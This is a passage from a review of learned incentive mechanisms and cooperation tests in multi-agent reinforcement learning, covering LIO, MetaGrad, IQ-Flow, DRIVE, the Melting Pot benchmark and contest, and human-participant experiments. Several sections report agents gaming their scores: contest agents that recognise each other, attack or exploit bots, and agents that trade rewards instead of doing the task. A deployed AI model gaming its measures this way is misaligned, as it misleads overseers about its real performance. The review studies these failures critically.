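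One of the eight dual-RL runs succeeded. It used the same random seed that Yang and colleagues had used to search for good training settings, so the settings were tuned to that particular sequence of random events. The method failed on the other seven seeds. A researcher who had run only the tuning seed would have reported that dual-RL solves Escape Room. Results from a handful of seeds also deserve suspicion when they favour a new method, although MetaGrad's average was so close to the optimum that few of its eight runs can have failed.

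The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was much smaller in the tax simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, where Yang and colleagues ran each method four times. Agents earn money under any tax rate, so the designer can always learn something about its policy from its reward. In Escape Room, the designer can't learn this way until the incentive for pulling passes 1. Cleanup has a similar threshold, which depends on how many apples the cleaner gives up.

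Escape Room is therefore a good test of whether a method can handle delayed effects, but it probably exaggerates how much meta-gradients would help in settings where small incentives already have small effects. The tax results were less stable. When the agents first trained without taxes, MetaGrad did better than the US federal tax schedule in three of four runs, but in the other, welfare dropped suddenly after about 150,000 episodes.

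### IQ-Flow and the failed replication

MetaGrad differentiates through the agents' updates, so it needs their parameters and gradients, which a company would be unlikely to give a regulator. Guresti and colleagues designed IQ-Flow to work without this information. It stores the agents' observations, actions and rewards, and uses these records to estimate each action's long-run value to the agent without incentives, to the agent with incentives, and to the group.

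IQ-Flow then compares an agent's best action with the group's. Suppose B is going to the door in ER(2, 1). The best action for A is to stay put, but the best action for the group is for A to pull the lever, so IQ-Flow changes the incentives until pulling is also best for A. If A is already at the lever, going to the door is best for both B and the group, so B should get no incentive. IQ-Flow still uses a meta-gradient, but it runs through IQ-Flow's own value estimates rather than the agents' learning.

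Guresti and colleagues compared IQ-Flow with their own reimplementation of MetaGrad. Their Escape Room totals exclude the cost of incentives, so the optimal totals are 28 and 45.

| Designer | ER(5, 2) | ER(10, 5) | Two-agent Cleanup, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGrad, original runs | Optimum | Optimum | Close to the upper bound |
| MetaGrad, reimplemented | Optimum | About the same as no incentives | Close to the upper bound |
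| IQ-Flow | Optimum, reached faster | Optimum, reached faster | Upper bound, with agents reset |

The reimplemented MetaGrad failed completely in ER(10, 5), where the original had found the optimum. Guresti and colleagues may have introduced an error when they rewrote the method in a different programming library, or the method may be so sensitive to its settings that even a careful team could not get it to work. They used the same learning rates in both games and changed only the amount of random exploration. Because they were developing a competing method, their failed replication is weak evidence that the original result was wrong. It is better evidence that MetaGrad is hard to use, since they had reproduced the result in the smaller game without trouble.

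The comparison in Cleanup has a similar weakness. The original MetaGrad received a simple signal of which agents had used their cleaning beam, but the reimplementation received every action instead. That change may partly explain why the reimplementation rewarded the harvester unnecessarily, which IQ-Flow did not do.

In Cleanup, IQ-Flow reached the upper bound in good runs, but its results varied widely late in training because the agents' policies drifted too far from what the mechanism had adapted to. Guresti and colleagues therefore reset the agents to untrained networks every 1,000 episodes and measured performance every 500. The designer kept learning throughout, so its best results come from guiding successive groups of untrained agents. They also froze a trained mechanism and tested it on new agents. A real institution could not reset agents that belong to other owners and would have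 to deal with experienced ones.

### Larger groups and the temptation to let others pay

In larger groups, the second-order dilemma over who rewards the cleaner can also disrupt learning. Dong and colleagues show how this happens, first in a one-step game with ten players.

Each player can contribute to a shared pot, free-ride on it, or stay out for a fixed reward. A fourth option is to contribute and also punish free-riders, at a cost of 0.35 for each one. The incentive to become a punisher instead of a mere contributor is

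$$-0.35\sum_{j\neq i}\theta^{j,D},$$

where $\theta^{j,D}$ is the probability that player $j$ free-rides. With two free-riders expected, a punisher does 0.7 worse than a contributor who leaves the punishing to others. The value is negative whenever anyone might free-ride, so punishing dies out, and contributing then dies out as well. Whatever mixture of strategies the population started with, it ended without cooperation.

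Dong and colleagues propose homophily as a remedy. In the one-step game, the smaller group, either contributors or punishers, switches to the larger group's behaviour with a probability of 0.2. Cooperation then becomes stable if enough players start as punishers. Raising the probability increases the share of starting mixtures that lead to cooperation, but that share levels off at about 0.4.

Dong and colleagues train agents in Cleanup and Harvest that learn to reward, punish or ignore each other. They group the agents by how much each harvested and cleaned over the last ten steps, and add a term in training that pushes agents in the same group to give the same incentives. If one harvester rewards a cleaner, the others in its group learn to do so too.

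Groups of three, five and ten agents in Cleanup and ten in Harvest, trained with five seeds each, reached stable cooperation after about 5 million steps. Agents trained with LIO learned to cooperate within 2 million steps in groups of three, but did less well in larger groups. In one run with five agents, some harvesters began to reward cleaners after about 2 million steps, while the others collected apples without rewarding the cleaners. The group's return went up and down until about 3.3 million steps, then rose as the harvesters' incentives became more alike. At the end, two agents cleaned and three harvested.

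The comparison with LIO does not isolate the effect of group size, because the larger maps also differ in their rules and in how much the agents can see. A better test is Dong and colleagues' own method with the homophily term removed. In Cleanup with five and ten agents, this version did worse than every method they compared it with, including selfish agents that gave no incentives. The selfish agents used a different learning algorithm, which may explain some of the difference, but the result still suggests that letting agents reward each other can make a larger group perform worse.

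Another variant trained the incentives to maximise all the reward an agent received, including incentives from others. The agents learned to reward each other regardless of what they did, and these rewards outweighed the rewards for apples. In these experiments, the recipient gets ten times what the giver loses, so agents could easily score highly by exchanging rewards without picking any apples.

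Homophily also requires every agent to train with the extra term. An owner who left it out would have an agent that collects apples and leaves the others to reward the cleaners. Dong and colleagues argue that their method avoids creating a further dilemma. This is true when all the agents follow it, but their owners would still face a dilemma over whether to include the term.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

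Recent work has mostly moved away from the standard tests or changed the agents themselves. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to LIO and shows a weakness in it. LIO agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma above, but did much worse when Altmann and colleagues rescaled the payoffs, although the game was still a prisoner's dilemma. One reason is that LIO's maximum incentive in this game is 3, which is enough to offset a gain of 1 from defecting, but not the gain of 10 an agent would get if every payoff were ten times as large.

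DRIVE has no fixed incentive values. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours the reward it just received. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference, which the first agent adds to its reward and the neighbour subtracts from its own. Suppose a defector gets 0 and an exploited cooperator averages −3. The defector sends 0, and the cooperator sends back −3 − 0 = −3. They end up swapping payoffs, with −3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

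| Your payoff after the exchange | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | −1 | 0 |
| You defect | −3 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better in both columns, and would still be better if every payoff were ten times as large. Altmann and colleagues prove that the incentives favour cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, but not that agents will learn to cooperate. They test the method in larger games, including Harvest with 12 agents. The scheme relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully. If the defector had reported −3 instead of 0, the difference would have been zero and the defector would have kept its gain.

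A central designer may also have to deal with agents whose skills and preferences it cannot see. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a designer that infers these hidden traits from past behaviour and builds a model to predict how the agents will respond. Training on this model reduces the amount of experience the designer needs with real agents. The designer obtained more reward and learned faster than the methods they compared it with in two tasks, placing five facilities for eight agents and sorting four agents into teams. In a tax simulation like Gather-Trade-Build, it matched the productivity of an ordinary reinforcement learner and achieved more equality.

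Zhang and colleagues did not test this designer in Escape Room, Cleanup or Harvest. The designer learns its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, which failed in Escape Room, and the tasks they chose give useful feedback on every policy. The mathematical argument for inferring traits also assumes that each agent's response to a mechanism is fixed. The agents in the facility task fit this assumption because they follow set rules, but those in the tax simulation keep learning.

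*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) takes examples of behaviour, ranked by how well the group withstands disruptions, and infers rewards that would produce the better ones. Agents trained on these rewards let the shared resource collapse less often. The method requires seeing the whole state and knowing in advance when disruptions will happen.

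Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, obtain cooperation without outside incentives. They train agents whose objectives take account of how well the others are doing, but which cannot see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses this prediction to estimate how well the others are doing. In Escape Room, Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the best of these agents earned more reward as a group than ordinary learners. In the first two environments, they did as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards.

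In the most productive groups, one agent often earned almost nothing, which collective return alone would not have shown. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added a running record of each agent's returns across episodes, so that an agent that had earned more than the others valued further gains less. With this record, the agents in Escape Room shared the work of pulling the lever.

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also deals with unequal returns, in a four-agent Harvest where two agents start close to the apples and two far away. Training on the collective return preserved the orchard but left the distant agents with lower returns. The paper's method, which changes the agents' learning updates directly, gave fairer results. Gallego notes that the turn-taking and fixed roles in the ten-agent Cleanup programs solve a coordination problem and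 are not what self-interested agents would settle on. All three approaches need control over how the agents learn or act, which an institution that can only offer incentives does not have.

Of these methods, IQ-Flow still has the best results for a central designer on the standard tests, reaching the optimum in ER(5, 2) and ER(10, 5) and the upper bound in two-agent Cleanup. Dong and colleagues achieved the strongest result for agents that reward each other in large groups, with stable cooperation among ten agents. Both results date from 2023 or earlier. Comparing them directly with newer methods would require running all the methods on the same maps, but so far each team has mostly chosen its own.

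### What the methods assume about recipients

The methods differ in how much they need to know about the agents they influence.

| Method | Knowledge of how recipients learn | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIO | Their parameters and updates, or a model of them | The others' actions |
| MetaGrad | Their parameters and updates, or a model of them | The state of the world and all actions |
| IQ-Flow | None | All agents' observations, actions and environment rewards |
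| Homophily | None | The others' actions and incentives, and the same extra training term in every agent |
| DRIVE | None | Truthful reports of rewards |

A model of the recipients can replace direct access to them, at least in small games. Yang and colleagues trained a version of LIO in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their actions and then simulates their updates. It solved ER(2, 1) and ER(3, 2), though more slowly. But the simulation still uses the others' individual rewards and assumes that they learn by reinforcement learning. If a recipient learned in some other way, the giver would calculate the effect of its incentives using the wrong learning rule.

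In all five methods, recipients also cannot refuse incentives. An incentive becomes part of the reward that the recipient learns from, whether or not accepting it is a good idea. Yang and colleagues point out that a more intelligent agent might accept some incentives and reject others, depending on how it judges the giver. The partner that cooperated with a defecting LIO agent would have had good reason to refuse until it was offered more, since its cooperation was worth 2 to the giver and an incentive of just over 1 was enough to secure it.

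An incentive in these experiments also acts directly on the recipient's motivation, since a reward of 1.1 changes its network in the same way as 1.1 apples would. An incentive would work on an agent that has finished training, or that pursues a goal set by its owner, only if receiving it served the agent's existing goals. Yang and colleagues set aside the related problem of getting agents to reveal their preferences honestly, reasoning that a simulated agent's preferences are its reward function, which the incentives keep changing. That is reasonable for a simulation, but the owners of real agents have goals that the designer can't see, and they may gain by hiding them.

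The asymmetric Escape Room shows how much can depend on the recipient being a simple learner. One agent can only pull the lever or stay put, and a LIO agent has to reward it for pulling. The pair came close to the best total of 9, but the agent at the lever had an average reward below zero, even counting the incentives, so it would have done better by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that the incentives had to exceed the penalty of 1 for moving only early in training. By the time they fell below it, the recipient was in the habit of pulling and explored too little to discover that staying put had become the better choice. An agent that kept track of its own rewards would have stopped pulling, and the LIO agent would have had to raise the incentive again.

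## Tests with unfamiliar partners and fresh agents

When two LIO agents solve Cleanup together, one ends up cleaning the river and the other picking apples. If a researcher trained several such pairs and then swapped partners, two harvesters from different pairs would probably find no apples growing, because neither cleans the river, and two cleaners would keep the river clean but eat very little. The original pair's near-optimal score does not show that each agent has learned only half of a solution. Agents that train together adapt to each other's habits, so their score may depend on those habits as much as on any general ability to cooperate.

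Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the share may change from day to day. The cars have to drive well both among strangers and when nearly every other car behaves exactly as they do. The first version of Melting Pot tests groups of agents in both situations.

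### The Melting Pot protocol

A Melting Pot test has five steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents, called the focal population, in a substrate. They can use any training method, as long as the agents never practise on the test scenarios.
2. The developers of Melting Pot separately train a background population of bots. They give the bots extra rewards for the behaviour they want, and sometimes join several learned behaviours with a short script. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only while other players are cleaning.
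3. A scenario fills some of the places in the game with focal agents and the rest with bots. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority.
4. The agents play without any further learning.
5. The result is the average return of the $m$ focal agents, leaving out the bots:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} R_i.$$

How agents are picked in step 3 matters a great deal for social dilemmas. In version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues draw each focal agent at random from the trained group, and the same agent can fill several places. Suppose a group of seven has learned that two agents always clean and the other five always eat. In a scenario with four focal agents and three bots that never clean, the chance that none of the four is a cleaner is $(5/7)^4$, or about 0.26, so nobody would clean the river in roughly a quarter of the episodes.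 A group whose agents choose their roles by looking at the river and at each other would not have this problem.

Leibo and colleagues' first version also has a universalization test, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. This reveals agents that do well only because others behave differently from them. The test uses no bots, so it doesn't measure adaptation to strangers.

The map and the rules stay the same from training to test, so a good result is evidence about how agents handle new partners, not new environments. Some later tests of language-model agents also vary hidden rules between episodes.

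### A worked example of the scores

Returns in different games have different scales, so the developers convert them to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar R - \bar R_{\text{worst}}}{\bar R_{\text{best}} - \bar R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

The worst and best returns are those of the worst and best agents tested in that scenario. The worst agent usually acts at random. The best is often an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own reward and is meant to give a rough upper limit.

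Leibo and colleagues list the raw returns for the first version of Melting Pot. For example, in one scenario on the open map of Commons Harvest, 14 focal agents share the orchard with two bots that overharvest and readily shoot other players. A harder scenario has ten focal agents and six such bots. The table shows the returns of agents trained with V-MPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The selfish agents were trained on their own rewards and the prosocial ones on the group's average reward.

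| Agents | Return in training | Return with 2 bots | Score | Return with 6 bots | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish V-MPO | 16.3 | 16.2 | 0.42 | 15.9 | 0.94 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 65.7 | 24.5 | 1.00 | 13.4 | 0.77 |
| Exploiter | – | 16.1 | 0.42 | 16.5 | 0.99 |
| Random | 30.0 | 10.1 | 0.00 | 2.3 | 0.00 |

With two bots, the best return is 24.5 and the worst is 10.1, so the selfish V-MPO agents score (16.2 − 10.1) / (24.5 − 10.1) = 0.42. With six bots, the best return is 16.7, from selfish agents trained with two other algorithms. The V-MPO agents collect slightly less than with two bots, but their score more than doubles because the agents they are compared with do worse. The scores can therefore rank agents within a scenario, but not compare an agent's performance across scenarios.

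The raw returns show the effect of unfamiliar partners more clearly than the score does. In training, the prosocial agents collected four times as much as the selfish ones, which stripped the orchard and did worse than agents moving at random. With two unfamiliar bots among the 16 players, the prosocial agents' return fell by 63%, yet their score was a perfect 1.00. With six bots, their return fell below that of the selfish agents, which lost almost nothing because they had not been cooperating.

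The exploiter is a poor upper limit here because it is as selfish as the other agents, and a group of selfish agents overharvests even after training on the exact scenario. Agapiou and colleagues report similar problems in version 2.0. In the Clean Up scenario with three free-riding bots, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, which makes the other agents' scores look too high. In Coins, the random agent's return was so negative that every trained agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate.

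### Baselines in Clean Up and Commons Harvest

For version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents with three algorithms: V-MPO, a simpler actor-critic method, and OPRE, which was designed for games with several players. The selfish agents did better on average across all the games. One reason is that an agent rewarded for everybody's work has trouble telling which of its own actions helped, and it may learn to do nothing while the others earn its reward.

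In Clean Up the order was reversed, and only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than acting at random. Prosocial agents also did best in the open and partnership maps of Commons Harvest. The researchers did not tune the algorithms carefully, and they present the results as what standard methods achieve, so a better-trained selfish agent might narrow the gap.

The average hides large differences between scenarios. These are the returns per focal agent in Clean Up from the first version:

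| Other players | Selfish V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents it trained with | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| Four bots that nearly always clean | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| Three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Copies of itself | 0.9 | 13.5 | – |

The selfish agents earned nothing among themselves, but 280 each when four altruistic bots cleaned the river. In that scenario a focal agent does best by eating, and cleaning lowers its score. A high score there is therefore evidence that an agent noticed others were cleaning the river, but not that it would ever clean. The prosocial agents' return fell by 93% when every player was a copy of the same agent, which suggests that they had divided the work between specialists.

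Some scenarios in version 2.0 are better tests of conditional cooperation. In one, six focal agents play with a bot that cleans the river only while at least two others are cleaning. In another, the threshold is three. The focal agents therefore gain an extra cleaner only if enough of them clean the river themselves.

A high score in Commons Harvest can be poor evidence that agents will share an orchard peacefully. Agapiou and colleagues describe how focal agents can handle overharvesting bots on the open map: they harvest sustainably and shoot visitors that come too close to a patch. On the closed map, agents can each guard a room. In Leibo and colleagues' tests there, selfish V-MPO agents kept 97% of their training return when two of the 16 players were bots, and collected nearly four times as much as the prosocial agents. They probably did well because a guarded room depends so little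 on what strangers do.

### The Melting Pot Contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used the protocol on a larger scale, with more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Each team submitted agents for four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls for reward and can break into each other's rooms. The organisers rescaled the returns so that a score above 1 meant beating the best baseline from version 2.0.

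| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | 23 | 8 |

Eight teams beat the baseline in each phase, though not necessarily the same eight. Trivedi and colleagues report only these counts, not how much each team's score changed. The counts are some evidence that success on the public scenarios carried over to the hidden ones, but the organisers later concluded that the hidden scenarios had been more similar to the public ones than intended. Teams had also received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios during the ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents in response.

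The winning entry in 2023 used hand-written rules for each game and no machine learning. In Clean Up, its agents first walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest become harvesters. A cleaner leaves the river if it has seen no waste for 20 steps or if enough other players are in the water, and it returns when the apples run out. The agents assign roles after seeing who is there, which solves the problem of random selection. In Gallego's more recent experiments with Cleanup, a language model writes this kind of program instead of a person.

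Other strong entries trained agents with hand-made incentives. One team rewarded players that had recently cleaned whenever anybody ate an apple. Another gave each agent the group's average reward plus a bonus for clearing waste that was smaller than the reward for an apple. The agents then met the strangers without these incentives. They could go on cleaning because they had stopped learning, so the contest doesn't show whether cooperation would have lasted if they had kept learning. Cooperation collapsed in Baumann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where the agents kept learning after the planner was switched off.

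The contest ranked teams by focal return, and many teams raised it in ways the organisers had not wanted. In Territory, the winning agents fired a harmless beam at the start of the game as a signal. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger and tried to shoot it. Trivedi and colleagues show a scenario in which two focal agents eliminate the only bot and then share its territory. In Clean Up, some agents used a line-up to recognise each other, started cleaning to prompt bots that clean when others do, and then stopped while the bots carried on.

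Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was worst with hand-written rules. This counts as success under the scoring formula, which leaves out the bots' returns. Few people would want this behavior from agents that will share a road or a market with strangers. Measuring the bots' returns as well would have revealed the problem, and both versions of Melting Pot propose this as a secondary measure.

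The two top teams also owed their rank to a few games and did badly in others. In an analysis of eight teams, the overall winner had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues tested how well a team's results in some scenarios predict its results in others. They scaled scores from 0 to 1, fitted their models to 90% of the results and predicted the rest. Using a team's average score as the prediction gave a mean squared error of 0.042, or a typical error of about 0.2. A model that also used the game and the type of scenario reduced the typical error to about 0.11.

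Even for the same agents in the same four games, an average score predicted the score in the next scenario only roughly, and knowing the kind of scenario cut the error by about half. Predictions about other AI agents in a different setting would be based on much less information.

### New partners and new recipients

Melting Pot tests whether *agents* can cope with new partners. For an incentive designer, it matters more whether a *mechanism* works on new agents. These questions are easy to confuse because both involve unfamiliar agents, but they need different experiments.

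| | New partners | New recipients |
|---|---|---|
| What training produced | Policies | An incentive function |
| What stays fixed in the test | The policies | The incentive function |
| Who learns during the test | Nobody | The recipients |
| What a good result means | The agents do well among strangers | The incentives lead other agents to cooperate |

Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other. A bonus for cleaning might teach any group of fresh agents to clean, yet produce agents that keep cleaning while strangers eat all the apples. Agents might also learn to judge strangers very well from training with an incentive function that doesn't work on fresh agents.

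Melting Pot's scenarios are badly suited to testing mechanisms like LIO and IQ-Flow. These mechanisms work by influencing what recipients learn, and the bots in the scenarios do not learn. A bot with a fixed policy of free-riding would keep free-riding however large a bonus it was offered.

### A frozen mechanism with fresh agents

IQ-Flow, a mechanism by Guresti and colleagues, learns incentives from records of the agents' behaviour and needs no access to their learning rules. The researchers trained it in two-agent Cleanup on the 7×7 map, froze it, and tested it with new agents that learned from scratch. These agents learned much faster and reached a higher return than a pair trained on shared reward.

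The return from shared reward had served as the upper bound in the other experiments. This result also shows that the game allows higher returns than that bound, which was only what one training method could reach.

IQ-Flow probably did better than shared reward because it is easier to learn from. It can't have won by removing the conflict of interest, because shared reward removes that too. An incentive for cleaning can arrive as soon as an agent cleans. Under shared reward, the agent has to wait until somebody eats an apple, and it is also rewarded for apples it did nothing to produce. An agent that already understood how the river affects the orchard would gain less from this help, so the test may not predict how much IQ-Flow would help such an agent. A third group with a fixed bonus for every cell of waste cleared would have shown how much of the advantage came from IQ-Flow's learned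 incentives, and how much from rewarding cleaning directly.

Guresti and colleagues give a good reason to expect their mechanism to work on other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, its incentives meant that cooperating earned a higher reward whatever the other player did, so any agent that maximises its reward should cooperate, however it learns. But an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has only five situations to consider: the first round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Cleanup has far too many for the mechanism to have been trained on them all, and the mechanism's incentives could be wrong in situations that only a new kind of agent would reach.

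The late instability in Cleanup, when the agents' policies drifted away from the mechanism, may be an example. This may be because experienced agents repeat the same behavior, so the mechanism gets little new information about the alternatives. Something similar seems to have happened to LIO's incentive function, which began to reward missed shots after its partner had stopped missing.

The resets to untrained agents every 1,000 episodes may make the test with fresh agents easier than it sounds. If the frozen mechanism came from training with these resets, it had already guided many groups of untrained agents. Such agents also explore a lot, so they soon find whatever the mechanism rewards. An agent with settled habits formed elsewhere is a harder case, and a frozen mechanism cannot adjust to it.

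The new agents differed from the original ones only in their starting networks. The map, the number of agents and the actor-critic learning algorithm stayed the same. Neither Guresti and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues, in their paper on LIO, tested a trained incentive function on a different map or on recipients with a different learning algorithm. Changing the group size would take some redesign, because IQ-Flow's incentive function has an input for each agent's action and an output for each agent's incentive.

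A stronger test would be modeled on Melting Pot. Researchers could train a mechanism on several maps and several kinds of learner, freeze it, and test it on held-out maps and learners. The held-out learners could include agents that had already learned to free-ride. Researchers would score the mechanism by the whole group's environment reward and report the cost of the incentives separately.

### LIO with an ordinary learner

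In both of these tests, somebody wants the whole group or the agents under test to do well. But an agent that gives incentives for its own benefit may treat an unfamiliar partner quite differently from one of its own kind. In Yang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself, because the partner couldn't give it anything to offset the gain from defecting.

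LIO's incentive function still got an unfamiliar type of partner to cooperate. The partner learned by policy gradient, as LIO assumes, so this did not test LIO against an unfamiliar learning rule. The pair's total of about −3 was better than the −4 from mutual defection. But an owner who released a LIO agent among ordinary learners could expect it to use incentives to get them to cooperate while defecting itself.

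This would score as a success on Melting Pot's main measure. As the focal player, the LIO agent gets an environment return of 0, the highest possible in this game and better than the −1 it gets with another LIO agent. Only the partner's return, or the pair's total, would show the problem.

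## Experiments with human participants

The unfamiliar partners in those tests were still small programs trained to play the same games. People are a harder test because they read the instructions, think about a scheme before responding to it, and bring habits from outside the game. One experiment compared people with trained agents in Cleanup. Three other studies trained a mechanism on simulated players and then tried it on people, but in games much simpler than Cleanup or Harvest, with no map and only one or two choices per player each round.

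### People and agents in Clean Up

For *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) recruited 120 people to play Clean Up for money in groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and each player saw only their own bar. Half the groups started with each condition.

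*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reinterprets the same statistics from the same participants, so the two papers count as one experiment rather than a finding and its replication.

For comparison, the researchers trained 120 agents per condition with ordinary reinforcement learning plus a reward for reputation:

$$r_{\text{rep}} = -\alpha \max(\bar c - c,\, 0) - \beta \max(c - \bar c,\, 0),$$

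where $c$ is how much the agent has recently cleaned and $\bar c$ is the group's average. With $\alpha$ around 2.7 and $\beta$ around 0.18, the penalty for cleaning less than the average is 15 times as steep as the penalty for cleaning more. Agents in the anonymous condition had poorer information about the others' cleaning. (The 2021 paper describes a limited viewing range and the 2025 paper describes added noise, although the reported results are identical.)

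| | Anonymous | Identifiable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, collective return | 982 | 1,227 | +25% |
| People, steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | +18% |
| Agents, collective return | 339 | 604 | +78% |
| Agents, steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | +41% |

The agents matched people in the direction of the effect but not in its size. Different rules may explain part of the gap, because the researchers adjusted the game to suit human reaction times. With waste in 30% of the river, the chance of an apple at each spot was 0.067 per step for people and 0.0019 for agents, about 36 times higher for people. In the human version, apple growth also did not slow until waste covered more than 30% of the river. Running the agents under the human rules would show how much of the gap remains.

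Even the match in direction is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers gave the agents a motive that depends on knowing how much others clean, then made that information worse in one condition. The 2025 paper argues that earlier cooperative agents, such as those that dislike unequal rewards, would not have predicted the effect, since nothing in their motives depends on who is who. To predict it with trained agents, a researcher would already have to suspect that people care about their reputation. (They did seem to care. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 when identifiable and 1.8 when anonymous.)

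Turn-taking is a fairer test because nobody built it into the agents. McKee and colleagues scored the order in which players entered the river on a scale from 0 (one player took every turn) to 1 (all five rotated). Identifiability raised the score from 0.56 to 0.75 among agents and from 0.58 to 0.62 among people. Both papers treat this as a match between agents and people, and groups of people with higher scores did earn more. But if each entrant were drawn at random from the five players, the score would average about 0.59. The identifiable agents had learned something like a rota, while the order among people was hardly distinguishable from chance on this measure.

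People's returns also did not differ significantly between the first and last episodes in either condition, though with 12 groups in each comparison, the test could have missed a small improvement. The agents, by contrast, each trained for 100 million steps. LIO relies on its recipients' learning, and a group of people would learn very little in 14 episodes.

### The dilemma for people

McKee and colleagues checked that their version of Clean Up was a social dilemma for the participants. They counted a person as cooperating in an episode if they cleaned for at least 76 steps, a cut-off set using a statistical method that finds the natural break in the data. They then compared how many apples each person collected, leaving out fines.

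| Apples per person | No others cooperate | All four others cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 150 | 372 |
| Person defects | 110 | 466 |

The two ends of this Schelling diagram meet the conditions for a dilemma because of greed. A free-rider in an otherwise cooperative group collected 93 more apples than people did when everyone cooperated. Fear gave no reason to defect, because someone who cleaned alone did better than people in groups where everybody defected, as in the earlier diagram for trained agents.

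Unlike those agents, the participants chose their own roles, so cooperators and defectors may also have differed in skill. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, since a "defector" could clean for 75 steps. A second analysis avoids the cut-off. Within a group, each extra step a person spent cleaning was associated with about one fewer apple, relative to the group's average. Between groups, each extra step of average cleaning was associated with 3.7 more apples per person.

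An apple was worth half a penny, so a person gained about 47 pence per episode by free-riding in a cooperative group. If people cared only about money, a bonus slightly above that for each cooperator would remove the incentive to free-ride in such a group. The experiment included no bonus, but making players identifiable still raised the group's earnings by about £1.22 per episode. The colours and the bars changed together, so it is unclear whether being recognisable or having a public record of cleaning mattered more.

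### A redistribution rule chosen by vote

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to divide a shared fund among four players. In each of ten rounds, one player (the "head") receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Everyone decides how many coins to contribute, the fund grows by 60%, and the mechanism pays it out. Each contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, so if the mechanism pays equal shares, every player gets 0.4 back, which leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off.

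Unequal endowments make the problem harder. Suppose the head has 10 coins, the other three players have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything, so that the fund grows from 16 to 25.6. A rule that Koster and colleagues call liberal egalitarian pays people according to the *fraction* of their coins they contributed, which gives each player 6.4. The head would do better to keep the 10 coins, but then the others would get only 3.2 each.

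The simulated players were recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier rounds, and they imitated people in pilot games. When voting, they favoured whichever mechanism paid them more relative to their endowment, a rule the researchers had also derived from human behaviour. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the mechanism to win these votes. The trained mechanism resembled the liberal egalitarian rule, except that it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

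New participants played ten rounds under the learned mechanism and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

| Rival mechanism | Votes | Share for the learned mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| People trained for about an hour to divide the fund | 244 | 63.3% |

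The liberal egalitarian rule was the strongest hand-written rule both in simulation, where it won a tournament against the others, and with people, where it was the hardest to beat. The learned mechanism's lead over it was small, and with the most unequal endowments there was no reliable difference. These results measure popularity, so they can't be compared directly with gains in collective return.

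### A planner for a shared pool

A later game, from *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), is closer to Harvest because overuse destroys the resource. A planner hands out units from a pool that holds at most 200. Four players each decide how much of their allocation to return, and whatever they return grows by 40%. If the planner gives each player 50 units and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28, the 42 returned units grow to 58.8, which is all that remains for the next round. When the planner allocates the whole pool, players must return about 71% of what they receive to keep it steady.

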